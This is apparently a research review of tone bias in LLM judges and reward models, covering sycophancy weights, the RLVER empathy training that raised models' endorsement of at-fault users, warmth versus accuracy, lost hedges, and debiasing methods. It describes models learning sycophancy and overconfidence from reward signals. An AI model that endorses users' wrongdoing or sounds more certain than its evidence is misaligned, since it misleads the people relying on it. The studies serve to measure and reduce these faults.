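Developers can give written principles to a language model that labels the pairs, but its labels may still reward what the principles forbid. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found a case of this with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. They turned the constitution into 329 criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored answers on these criteria. Each model also read the whole constitution and ranked the same answers by how well they followed it.

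Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a reward to each model's rankings as a weighted sum of the model's scores on each criterion. This gives every criterion a visible weight, whereas an ordinary reward model spreads a feature's influence over billions of parameters. The weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A reward fitted to Gemma's labels would therefore score sycophantic responses higher, even though Gemma was told to apply the constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

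The criterion measures whether the substance of an answer has moved towards what the user wants to hear, so the results are not evidence that Gemma rewards warmth. The grader compares the answer with a fresh answer to the same request without the user's opinion. A higher rating for a poem that the user likes would count. The instructions exclude differences in tone or warmth, so a warm answer with an unchanged verdict scores zero. The researchers' first version of the criterion looked for features such as praise, but they replaced it because praise can be deserved.

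The positive weight does not show that Gemma is indifferent to warmth either. If answers that give in to the user also tend to sound warmer, and no other criterion captures warmth, the sycophancy weight could include some of warmth's effect. The researchers have released the answers, scores and rankings, so someone could test whether warmth predicts Gemma's rankings among answers with the same substance by grading each answer's warmth separately and refitting the weights.

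The same study provides direct evidence that reward models learn bias from labels, although it tested gender bias rather than tone bias. Each label recorded which of two jobs suited a person better. Gaebler and colleagues changed a growing share of the labels that went against gender stereotypes, trained five ordinary reward models on the results, and used each one to select training answers for language models. The more labels they changed, the more often the trained language models recommended stereotypical jobs. The effect also appeared in film recommendations, which were not in the altered data.

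Rewards built from the 89 criteria passed on much less of the bias, because none of the criteria measures which gender a recommendation favours. Similarly, a reward without a criterion for cheerfulness should not easily learn to prefer it, except through criteria that cheerful answers satisfy more often. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with tone. It would need only pairs of equally good answers and labels that favour the cheerful answer at different rates.

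### Tone in human preference data

Human labels are biased by tone too. Arena's voters favour positive answers, and the crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* overlooked more errors when an answer sounded assertive. How strongly a reward model can learn to favour a tone from human labels depends on how often that tone differs between chosen and rejected answers.

In one widely used dataset, the difference in tone between chosen and rejected texts appears to be tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations. Chosen texts expressed joy and love slightly more often, and rejected ones expressed anger slightly more often. The correlation with being chosen was about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers. If half of all texts were positive and half negative,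 a correlation of 0.017 would mean that about 50.9% of chosen texts and 49.1% of rejected ones were positive.

These correlations may understate the influence of tone. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected texts are identical up to the last reply. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters, which suggests that they measured entire conversations. If so, the shared text would dilute any difference between the replies. Pooling all texts also hides any effect in the few pairs where the tone differs clearly. A better estimate would compare only the final replies and report how often the more positive one was chosen.

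Sentiment is also a poor measure of empathy. "That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry you went through it" acknowledges a user's feelings, but a program that counts positive and negative words could rate it as negative. One pair in HH-RLHF shows the opposite problem. A user says that drinking a lot of alcohol feels good, and the rejected reply begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake". The chosen reply opens less cheerfully but offers more support, suggesting deep breaths or mindfulness as other ways to calm down. Oprea and Bâra estimated how much each word contributed to a reward model's score and found that "glad" slightly raised the rejected reply's score, but "drink" lowered it by more.

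Preferences about tone are clearer when users ask for personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and dispreferred answers to 1,404 such requests from three datasets, with most requests coming from PRISM. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language (roughly, suggesting rather than telling). They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to recommend indirect action.

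This pattern suggests that the labels reward acknowledging users' feelings more than accepting their assumptions, although a test that finds no difference in framing could have missed a small one. It also suggests that softer wording can help answers to personal questions, whereas hedges hurt answers to factual ones. A reward model trained on labels for both kinds of question could learn to weight soft wording differently depending on the context. But Cheng and colleagues compared existing answers rather than rewrites, so the preferred answers may also have been better in other ways. UltraFeedback, the source of 99 of the requests, uses AI feedback, so not all of the labels come from people.

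### Cool and confident by default

The leanings of finished reward models don't simply match the human preference for positive or validating answers. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two Skywork reward models and four prompted judges from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families on questions about values, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o wrote answers with different views and rewrote them in combinations of four style traits: verbose or concise, easy or hard to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold.

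When given no information about the user, the models tended to favour cold, formal answers over warm ones. Ghate and colleagues suggest that this reflects the professional tone of the data used to train assistants. The models preferred cold wording on questions about family or religion, which suggests that judges' bias against emotional wording extends beyond mathematics and science. However, the cold versions were also more formal, so a preference for formality could explain some of the result.

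The evidence on confidence is less consistent. In their results, Ghate and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 mini as favouring confident answers, but in their discussion they attribute a preference for verbose and confident answers to five of the six models. In JudgeBiasBench, though, reward models seem more vulnerable to confidence than to emotion. Confident wording in the worse answer turned 6.3 to 28.1% of their correct verdicts wrong, while emotional wording turned 4.7 to 14.9% wrong.

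A developer can try to override a default by describing what the user wants. Ghate and colleagues gave six models profiles of users' values and preferred styles and asked which answer each user would prefer. The models were about 3 percentage points less accurate when the relevant style was warmth than when it was one of the other three styles. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, with no instruction about which mattered more, all six chose the answer with the preferred style more often, by an average margin of about 33 points. Telling a reward model that a user likes warm answers could therefore lead it to favour a warm answer that the user disagrees with.

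## What happens when models are trained on those rewards

A reward model that scores a tone slightly higher can produce a policy that uses that tone almost all the time, because training keeps shifting the policy towards higher-scoring responses. The size of the shift depends on both how much higher the tone scores and how hard the developer optimises.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

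Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and β sets the price of each unit of drift. To find the best policy, define

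π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and inserting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose that before training, a model gives a correct plain answer half the time and a wrong warm answer the other half, and that β is 0.05. If the correct answer gets a reward of 1.0 and the wrong one gets 0.8, training makes the correct answer exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, times as likely as the wrong one, so the wrong answer appears about 2% of the time. If the reward model adds 0.3 for warmth, the wrong answer gets 1.1 and appears 88% of the time. The table shows how often the wrong answer appears for other values.

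| β | No warmth bonus | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| 0.02 | below 0.1% | 0.7% | 99% |

A lower β means stronger optimisation, which reduces errors when the bonus is smaller than the quality gap of 0.2 and increases them when it is larger.

In the example, the policy cannot give an answer that is both warm and correct. If it could, and the starting model gave all three answers equally often, the warm correct answer would earn a reward of 1.3 and appear 98% of the time after training, while the wrong answer would stay at about 2%. But if the starting model gave the warm correct answer only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, the wrong answer would appear 45% of the time after training. A warmth bonus therefore does the most damage when models rarely give answers that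 are both warm and correct.

By the same arithmetic, a weak preference in the labels can become an extreme one in the trained policy. The slight preference for jargon in the Skywork labels corresponds to a reward difference of 0.18. A policy that uses jargon in half of its answers before training uses it in 54.4% of them afterward if β is 1, and in 97% if β is 0.05.

GRPO, a common training method, can further enlarge small differences in reward. It samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If all four answers in a group are equally correct and one earns 0.02 more for its tone, the division causes that answer to be reinforced as strongly as if it had earned 0.2 more for being the only correct one.

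The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real runs usually stop earlier, so a small bonus may have much less effect than in these examples.

### Empathy training and endorsement

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, showed experimentally how a preference held by some users can spread to a model's replies to everyone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in an environment called RLVER, where the model talks with simulated users and the reward is each user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, plays the users from 500 profiles. In 24.6% of the profiles, the user privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, but the model being trained can't see this.

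Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of these validation seekers, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They trained one model at 12% and three at each of the other levels. Each run took 100 steps of GRPO with a β of 0.01. They used a fixed scale instead of dividing by the group's spread, so that the same difference in reward had the same effect in every run.

The trained models then replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, counted a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Each judge matched the human label on at least 96% of the 132 replies where two human annotators agreed. The judges rarely counted warmth alone as endorsement. They gave that label to only 7 of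 52 warm replies that also named the poster's fault.

Qwen2.5 endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault before training, and 34 to 36% after training without validation seekers. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation seekers raised the rate by about 3 points according to Qwen3.6 and 4 according to Gemma-4.

Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. The table shows how much endorsement rose, in percentage points, when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose these five runs for the test in advance.

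| Model | Validation seekers | Rise, Qwen3.6 as judge | Rise, Gemma-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, run 1 | 24.6% | 13 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, run 2 | 24.6% | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, run 1 | 50% | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, run 2 | 50% | 21 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 19 | 22 |

The six Qwen2.5 runs with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers rose by an average of 11.1 points with the request for honesty and 12.7 points without it. Single runs are noisy. Runs with the same mix of users differed by up to 12 points, and one run at 24.6% rose more than one at 50%. The Llama result is less clear because one Llama run without validation seekers rose by 6 points.

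The models did not become worse at telling who was at fault. They also endorsed more of the posters whom readers had not blamed, from 61% before training to between 67 and 78% with RLVER's usual mix of users. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two groups apart from the readiness to say yes. Let H be the endorsement rate for posters who were not at fault, F the rate for those who were, and z the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then

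discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A lower c means endorsing more readily. Increasing the share of validation seekers by 50 percentage points lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12, according to Qwen3.6's labels.

The reward formula can produce this pattern. A policy that cannot tell which users want validation learns the average reward for endorsement. If that average is the same whether or not the user was at fault, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by the same factor in both groups. A factor of 1.7 would raise endorsement from 34% to 47% for posters at fault and from 61% to 73% for posters not at fault, while d′ would stay at about 0.69. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the policy no longer had to average across goals. It endorsed at least 96% of validation seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed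 at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward based on the simulated user's emotion with a 1-to-10 rating of the whole conversation by an LLM judge, Qwen3.6. The judge did not have the user's profile, and its rubric did not mention agreement. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty was still 13 points higher when 50% of simulated users were validation seekers than when none were, compared with 17 points under the emotion reward. Without validation seekers, endorsement stayed within 3 points of the starting model. The judge itself therefore seems to have added little bias toward endorsement, but the conversations it rated included users' reactions, and it probably gave higher scores when users liked the replies.

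Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other developers had trained for empathy. According to both judges, five of the six usable models were more likely than their starting models to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1's endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%, while that of RLVER's own GRPO model rose by only 3 to 6 points. The exception was MINT-4B, one of two models for which the researchers had predicted a rise. Three of the six models come from the RLVER project, so they are not independent cases. All six also differ from their starting models in more than the reward.

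### Why common benchmarks missed it

Three existing tests barely registered the change, although endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points.

ELEPHANT's validation metric changed by −8 to +2 points. It measures emotional warmth, and it counted as validating 73 to 92% of the Qwen models' warm replies that named the poster's fault. A model that goes from warm criticism to warm endorsement therefore gets almost the same score.

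SycophancyEval tests, among other things, whether a model changes its answer to suit a user's opinion or backs down when the user asks "Are you sure?". The trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the starting model, and Llama's score rose by 6 points on one part. A model can become more willing to excuse a user's conduct without becoming more willing to change a factual answer.

EQ-Bench 3 uses an LLM judge to score emotional intelligence. The starting model scored 50.3 on it, and the trained models scored between 48 and 58. The scores did not rise or fall with the share of validation seekers, and they varied randomly between runs by about 4 points in either direction. To detect the shift, a test has to separate users who were at fault from those who were not and check whether the reply names the fault.

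### Does warmth itself lower accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether making a model warmer causes factual errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They then tested the warm models on trivia, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

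Their error rate was 7.4 points higher on average than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average.

To check whether fine-tuning alone caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. Compared with the originals, these models had error rates that ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a prompt, without fine-tuning, also increased errors, but less consistently.

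GPT-4o scored the answers, so a bias against warm wording could have inflated the gap. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report checking 470 outputs, half of them from the factual tasks, against human labels. These outputs varied in warmth, which makes a large scoring bias less likely.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied to the preprint in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that training on this kind of chat data can damage a model whatever the tone of the replies, because the conversations differ so much from the test questions. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and fine-tuned two versions of three models with about 8 billion parameters each, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table gives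 each version's change in score after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original replies | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
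| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

The warm versions scored 0.4 points higher than those trained on the original replies, averaged over the three models and the first three tests. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the conversations and the tests caused much of the loss.

Comparing a model before and after warmth training therefore cannot establish that warmth caused the errors. But Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and kept their accuracy. Differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Shi and colleagues used smaller models, almost ten times as many conversations and, for the open models, twice the learning rate, which could have caused enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of warmth. Their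 control also kept the original replies, while the warm version contained rewrites, so tone was not the only difference.

Shi and colleagues also used different tests. They gave models multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in free text. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the loss may appear mainly when a model writes out its answer. The reply by Shi and colleagues also could do little to test the claim about sycophancy, because the untrained Llama model already chose the user's opinion 96.3% of the time on their sycophancy test, which left little room for an increase.

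Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that constant warmth does reduce honesty. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. Training on uniformly warm answers lowered MASK honesty by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. When the tone varied with the subject, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. This experiment had no version with neutral answers, so it cannot isolate the effect of warmth.

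Their prompting experiment avoids fine-tuning damage. With the warm prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues, Llama's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA and from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA, but rose from 39.0% to 64.6% on GSM8K. GPT-4o-mini fell from 73.2% to 62.0% on TriviaQA. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could reject a correct answer worded differently. When the prompt asked for warmth only on emotional subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.6%.

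Both groups therefore seem partly right. Fine-tuning damage can explain much of the drop in small models' accuracy, but warmth in every reply can also lower it, depending on the model and task.

### Copying warmth and earning rewards for it

In supervised fine-tuning for warmth, the model copies examples that researchers deliberately made warm, and no judge rewards its answers during training. The results show what may happen once a model is warm, but not whether training on a judge's scores would make it warm. Many of the judges tested on mathematics and science would instead push a model towards a colder style.

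Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a judge did supply the reward. GLM-4-9B, an open model, scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's replies to emotional messages on three kinds of empathy. It also rated qualities such as clarity and accuracy, which counted less toward the reward, and very long replies lost points. After 500 steps of GRPO, Qwen's empathy score on a counselling benchmark rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score on MASK fell from 26% to 20%, while its GSM8K score did not change.

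The MASK drop is only seven or eight of 125 questions, so it could be chance. The experiment also had only one run and no comparison with a neutral reward, so training on these prompts could have caused the losses whatever the judge rewarded. And the judge was instructed to reward empathy, so its doing so is not tone bias.

### Overconfidence

Many judges favour plain statements over hedged ones, so training on their verdicts could make a model sound more certain than it should. Suppose half of a model's claims are safe (99% of them are true) and half are doubtful (60% of them are true). If the model hedges 10% of the safe claims and 90% of the doubtful ones, about 5% of its unhedged claims are false.

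Suppose plain wording earns 0.1 more reward and β is 0.05. At the optimum, the odds of a hedge fall by a factor of 7.4 for both kinds of claim. The model hedges 1.5% of the safe claims and 55% of the doubtful ones, and 13% of its unhedged claims are false. It makes the same claims as before, but the unhedged ones are less reliable. As with endorsement in the RLVER experiment, the threshold has shifted although the model can still distinguish the two groups.

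Losing hedges matters if people use them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedging an AI system's wrong statements reduced people's acceptance of those statements from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct statements, which had no hedges, did not change significantly. But the researchers placed these hedges knowing which statements were wrong. When the system's own uncertainty determined the placement, 13 of 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and hedging had no statistically significant effect on acceptance.

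A developer can also train a model on its own judgments, which could reinforce a preference for confident wording. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a training method that combines rewards from tasks with verifiable results and rewards from the model's evaluation of its own answers against a rubric. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on public and in-house preference data to make it a competent judge. If those data favoured confident wording, the model could learn that preference as a judge and then reward it in its own answers.

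Verifiable rewards offer some protection against tone bias. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, a bonus of 0.3 for confident wording cannot make the wrong answer score higher. The bonus can still train the model to drop hedges from correct answers, and it has more influence on open-ended questions that no program can check.

Some judge prompts explicitly favour confident answers. One in *Beacon* (2025) tells the judge to penalise evasive language and to rank a clear, justified and confident stance above an overly cautious one. The prompt targets a real fault, since models try to please users by avoiding a position. But if it were used as a training reward, it could also penalise caution that the evidence supports.

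### Tested and inferred links

A judge's tone bias can affect a model's behaviour through the judge's labels and a reward model trained on them, or directly if developers use the judge's scores as the reward. The experiments cover different parts of this process.

| Study | Starting point | End point | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Existing or added preference pairs | Reward model | Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness |
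| Gaebler and colleagues | Labels that the researchers altered | Model behaviour | Gender stereotypes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users' reactions, or a judge's ratings of the conversations | Model behaviour | Endorsement |
| Shi and colleagues, reward experiment | A judge's empathy scores | Model behaviour | Empathy |

None of the four studies traces a judge's measured tone bias through labels and a reward model to a policy's tone. Only Gaebler and colleagues followed a bias from labels through a reward model to behaviour, and that bias did not concern tone. Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the preference and measured the resulting behaviour, but the preference came from simulated users. The complete path is an inference from its separate parts, and so is the prediction that judges' preference for plain wording would make a model overconfident.

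## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

The remedies below try to remove tone bias before it affects a leaderboard or a training run. They change the judge's prompt, its training, the reward model or the question the judge has to answer. Panels of judges and regression controls leave each judge as it is and correct for its bias afterwards. Most tests of the remedies below put the wording that tends to raise scores on the worse answer, so a remedy that makes the judge penalize confident wording looks better than one that only stops the judge from rewarding it.

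### Warnings and self-criticism

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, an October 2026 study from Capital One, tested two remedies that need no training. Each of three judges received 500 items per bias. To test emotional tone, the researchers asked the judge to pick the most accurate of several answers to school science questions, and counted a preference for positive wording as bias. To test confidence, they used questions about common misconceptions and had a Llama model make the wrong answers sound certain and the right answers sound hedged. The rewriting did not always work. In the study's example, the wrong answer starts "It is an indisputable fact", but the right answer contains no hedge.

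The standard prompt already tells the judge to be objective and avoid bias. The first remedy adds a warning that describes the specific bias. In the second, the judge gives a verdict, writes a critique assessing whether the bias influenced that verdict, and then decides again. For comparison, the researchers also had a separate small model, RBD-8B, write the critique. Other researchers had fine-tuned it to recognise four biases, including emotional tone but not confidence. The table shows each judge's accuracy.

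| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | External detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotional tone** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| **Confidence** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
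| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |

In the emotional tone tests, the warning cut Claude's errors from 68 to 46 but did not help gpt-oss-120b, while self-critique helped all three judges. In the confidence tests, each remedy roughly halved the errors of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma. Claude made only five errors without either remedy. Results for the two remedies often differ by only a few items, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so it doesn't show which is better.

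The external detector, RBD-8B, helped on tone, which it was trained to detect, but slightly lowered two judges' accuracy on confidence, which was not in its training. Even training on a bias did not always help. RBD-8B was also trained to detect a preference for the first answer, yet with its critiques Gemma gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 60.4% of the time, down from 83.7%.

A warning requires little more than a longer prompt. Self-critique takes three calls per verdict instead of one, one of which produces a written analysis. The developer does not have to name the bias. Claude's accuracy on emotional tone was 90.2% when the critique prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias".

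It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reduced bias. The study measured accuracy only on the altered items, so some errors may come from a lack of knowledge. Self-critique also gives the judge a second attempt at the question. Useful controls would be the same items in neutral wording and a second pass in which the judge just checks its answer for mistakes.

A judge that critiques its own verdict for bias can usually find a plausible reason for that verdict, even when it is wrong. This weakness of self-critique shows most clearly with fake citations. Claude got 106 of those items wrong under the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them and self-critique only 28. In one item, the right answer denied a link between the MMR vaccine and autism but added "not totally sure though", while the wrong one cited Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper. In its critique, Claude called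 the paper fraudulent but still found no bias in its verdict, reasoning that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

The warning about emotional tone is also based on the assumption that judges favour positive language, but in the mathematics and science tests by Lukassen and colleagues, judges mostly marked it down. The warning might still help there because it also tells judges to disregard negativity, but a developer would have to test it on those rewrites.

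### Retraining the judge

Zhou and colleagues tried to make judges less sensitive to cues by training them on wrong answers that contain the cues. They had GPT-4o write additional answers to the prompts in a public set of preference pairs. Each new answer looked plausible but contained a subtle error and one prominent cue, such as emotional or confident wording. GPT-4o then checked that the original chosen answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new items.

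Judges that write out a verdict were trained in two stages. The first stage trained the judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. The second used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. Nearly all of the improvement came from the second stage. The first stage alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's bias sensitivity rate from 26.9% to 26.4%, and the second alone lowered it to 12.7%.

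For reward models, Zhou and colleagues used contrastive learning, which compares the chosen answer with several rejected ones at once. Let s⁺ be the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ that of the original rejected answer and s₁, s₂ and so on those of the wrong answers with cues. Training minimises

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …) ]

where τ is a constant, here 0.5. With only one rejected answer, this is the Bradley–Terry loss on a different scale. With several, training pushes hardest against whichever wrong answer scores highest. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2, the ordinary rejected answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 1.8. The confident answer then gets about five times as strong a push downwards as the ordinary one, because exp(0.8/0.5) is about 5.

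The table shows results across all the biases that apply to each kind of judge. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are general tests of judges. The comparison models had similar training, but without answers that contain cues.

| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
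| | Without cues | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| | With cues | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Without cues | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| | With cues | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Without cues, simpler loss | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 67.3% |
| | With cues | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% | 70.1% |

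Before training, confident wording caused Qwen2.5-7B to change 23.3% of its correct verdicts to incorrect ones, about twice the share for emotional wording. Zhou and colleagues report the rates after training only for all biases combined, so it is unknown how much of the improvement applies to tone.

All three judges scored about four points lower on JudgeBench than when trained without cues. This drop may be avoidable. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen reward model on the same data with a simpler pairwise loss, it scored 63.1% on JudgeBench, and its bias sensitivity rate was 14.4%, only slightly higher than with the contrastive loss. The judge that writes verdicts was trained on one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs. When it was trained on equal numbers of each, its bias sensitivity rate was no lower (11.9%), and its score on RMB, another general test, fell from 60.7%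 to 53.2%.

Another concern is that training may have taught the judges to penalise the cues. If a cue no longer mattered, a judge should be about equally accurate with and without it, but after training all three were five to seven points more accurate on the altered pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the cues' average pull towards the worse answer in the Llama reward model went from about +1.0 before training to −0.4 after. As with the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added, the cue always appears in a losing answer, which can teach a model to penalise it. The rewriting may also have made some worse answers easier to reject, which would raise any judge's accuracy. Only a test with the cue in the better answer could distinguish these explanations.

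### Editing a reward model

Retraining needs new data and computing time. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, presented a method that changes only the last layer of a finished reward model. Such a model first converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

BiasReducer edits only the weights w. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

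A small network learns to extract one number, z, from h for each of these attributes. For length, for example, it learns from word counts and from lengthened and shortened rewrites that z should rise as answers get longer. Hedging is the only attribute without rewrites, so its z depends entirely on a text measure, which may make it less reliable. When Liu and colleagues left out the rewrites for every attribute, the share of test rewrites that moved z in the expected direction fell from 99% to 75%.

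The next step is to work out how to change w. Let C be the covariance of h with z, that is, the direction in which h tends to move when the attribute increases. The new weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

and multiplying both sides by C gives

w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C)

Here w · C is the covariance between the reward and the attribute. A λ of 0.5 halves this covariance, 1 removes it, and 1.5 reverses it at half the original strength. BiasReducer tries 12 values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two points.

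Because this rule does not aim for zero bias, it can reverse a bias instead of removing it. For one reward model, the chosen combination began with a length edit at λ = 1.5, which reverses the model's length bias. An equally strong hedging edit would make a model that penalizes hedges reward them.

The last step selects edits for a new dataset without using its preference labels. BiasReducer ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the rewards vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the rewards, then adds the two ranks. The simple version applies the top edit, and the fuller version combines up to four edits within the same two-point limit.

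Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 Arena pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one had at least as much formatting. The third benchmark is the part of JudgeBiasBench that covers seven features of style, including emotional and confident wording. The table gives the average accuracy. The retrained models were fine-tuned further on preference data meant to reduce bias.

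| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The gains with up to four edits are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. They provide little evidence about tone, because Liu and colleagues give no separate results for hedging, confidence or emotional wording. Emotional tone is not one of the seven attributes, and emojis and exclamation marks are only a rough substitute for it. Hedging does not appear in the three selections that the paper lists in detail, all for one reward model.

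All three benchmarks also reward overcorrection. For example, a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, because every pair is built so that the shorter answer is correct. The two-point limit on ordinary pairs offers some protection against overcorrection, but a test on pairs where people preferred the longer or more confident answer would be more convincing.

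The edits carried over to training. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess their replies to 100 prompts. With the edited version, sycophantic replies fell from 8 to 4 for Qwen3-4B and from 11 to 3 for Llama-3.2-3B, and needlessly long replies fell by about 15 points for both. Quality ratings were the same or slightly higher. Claude also flagged replies that sounded more confident than their evidence supported, which is the measure closest to tone bias, but the published tables don't include those results.

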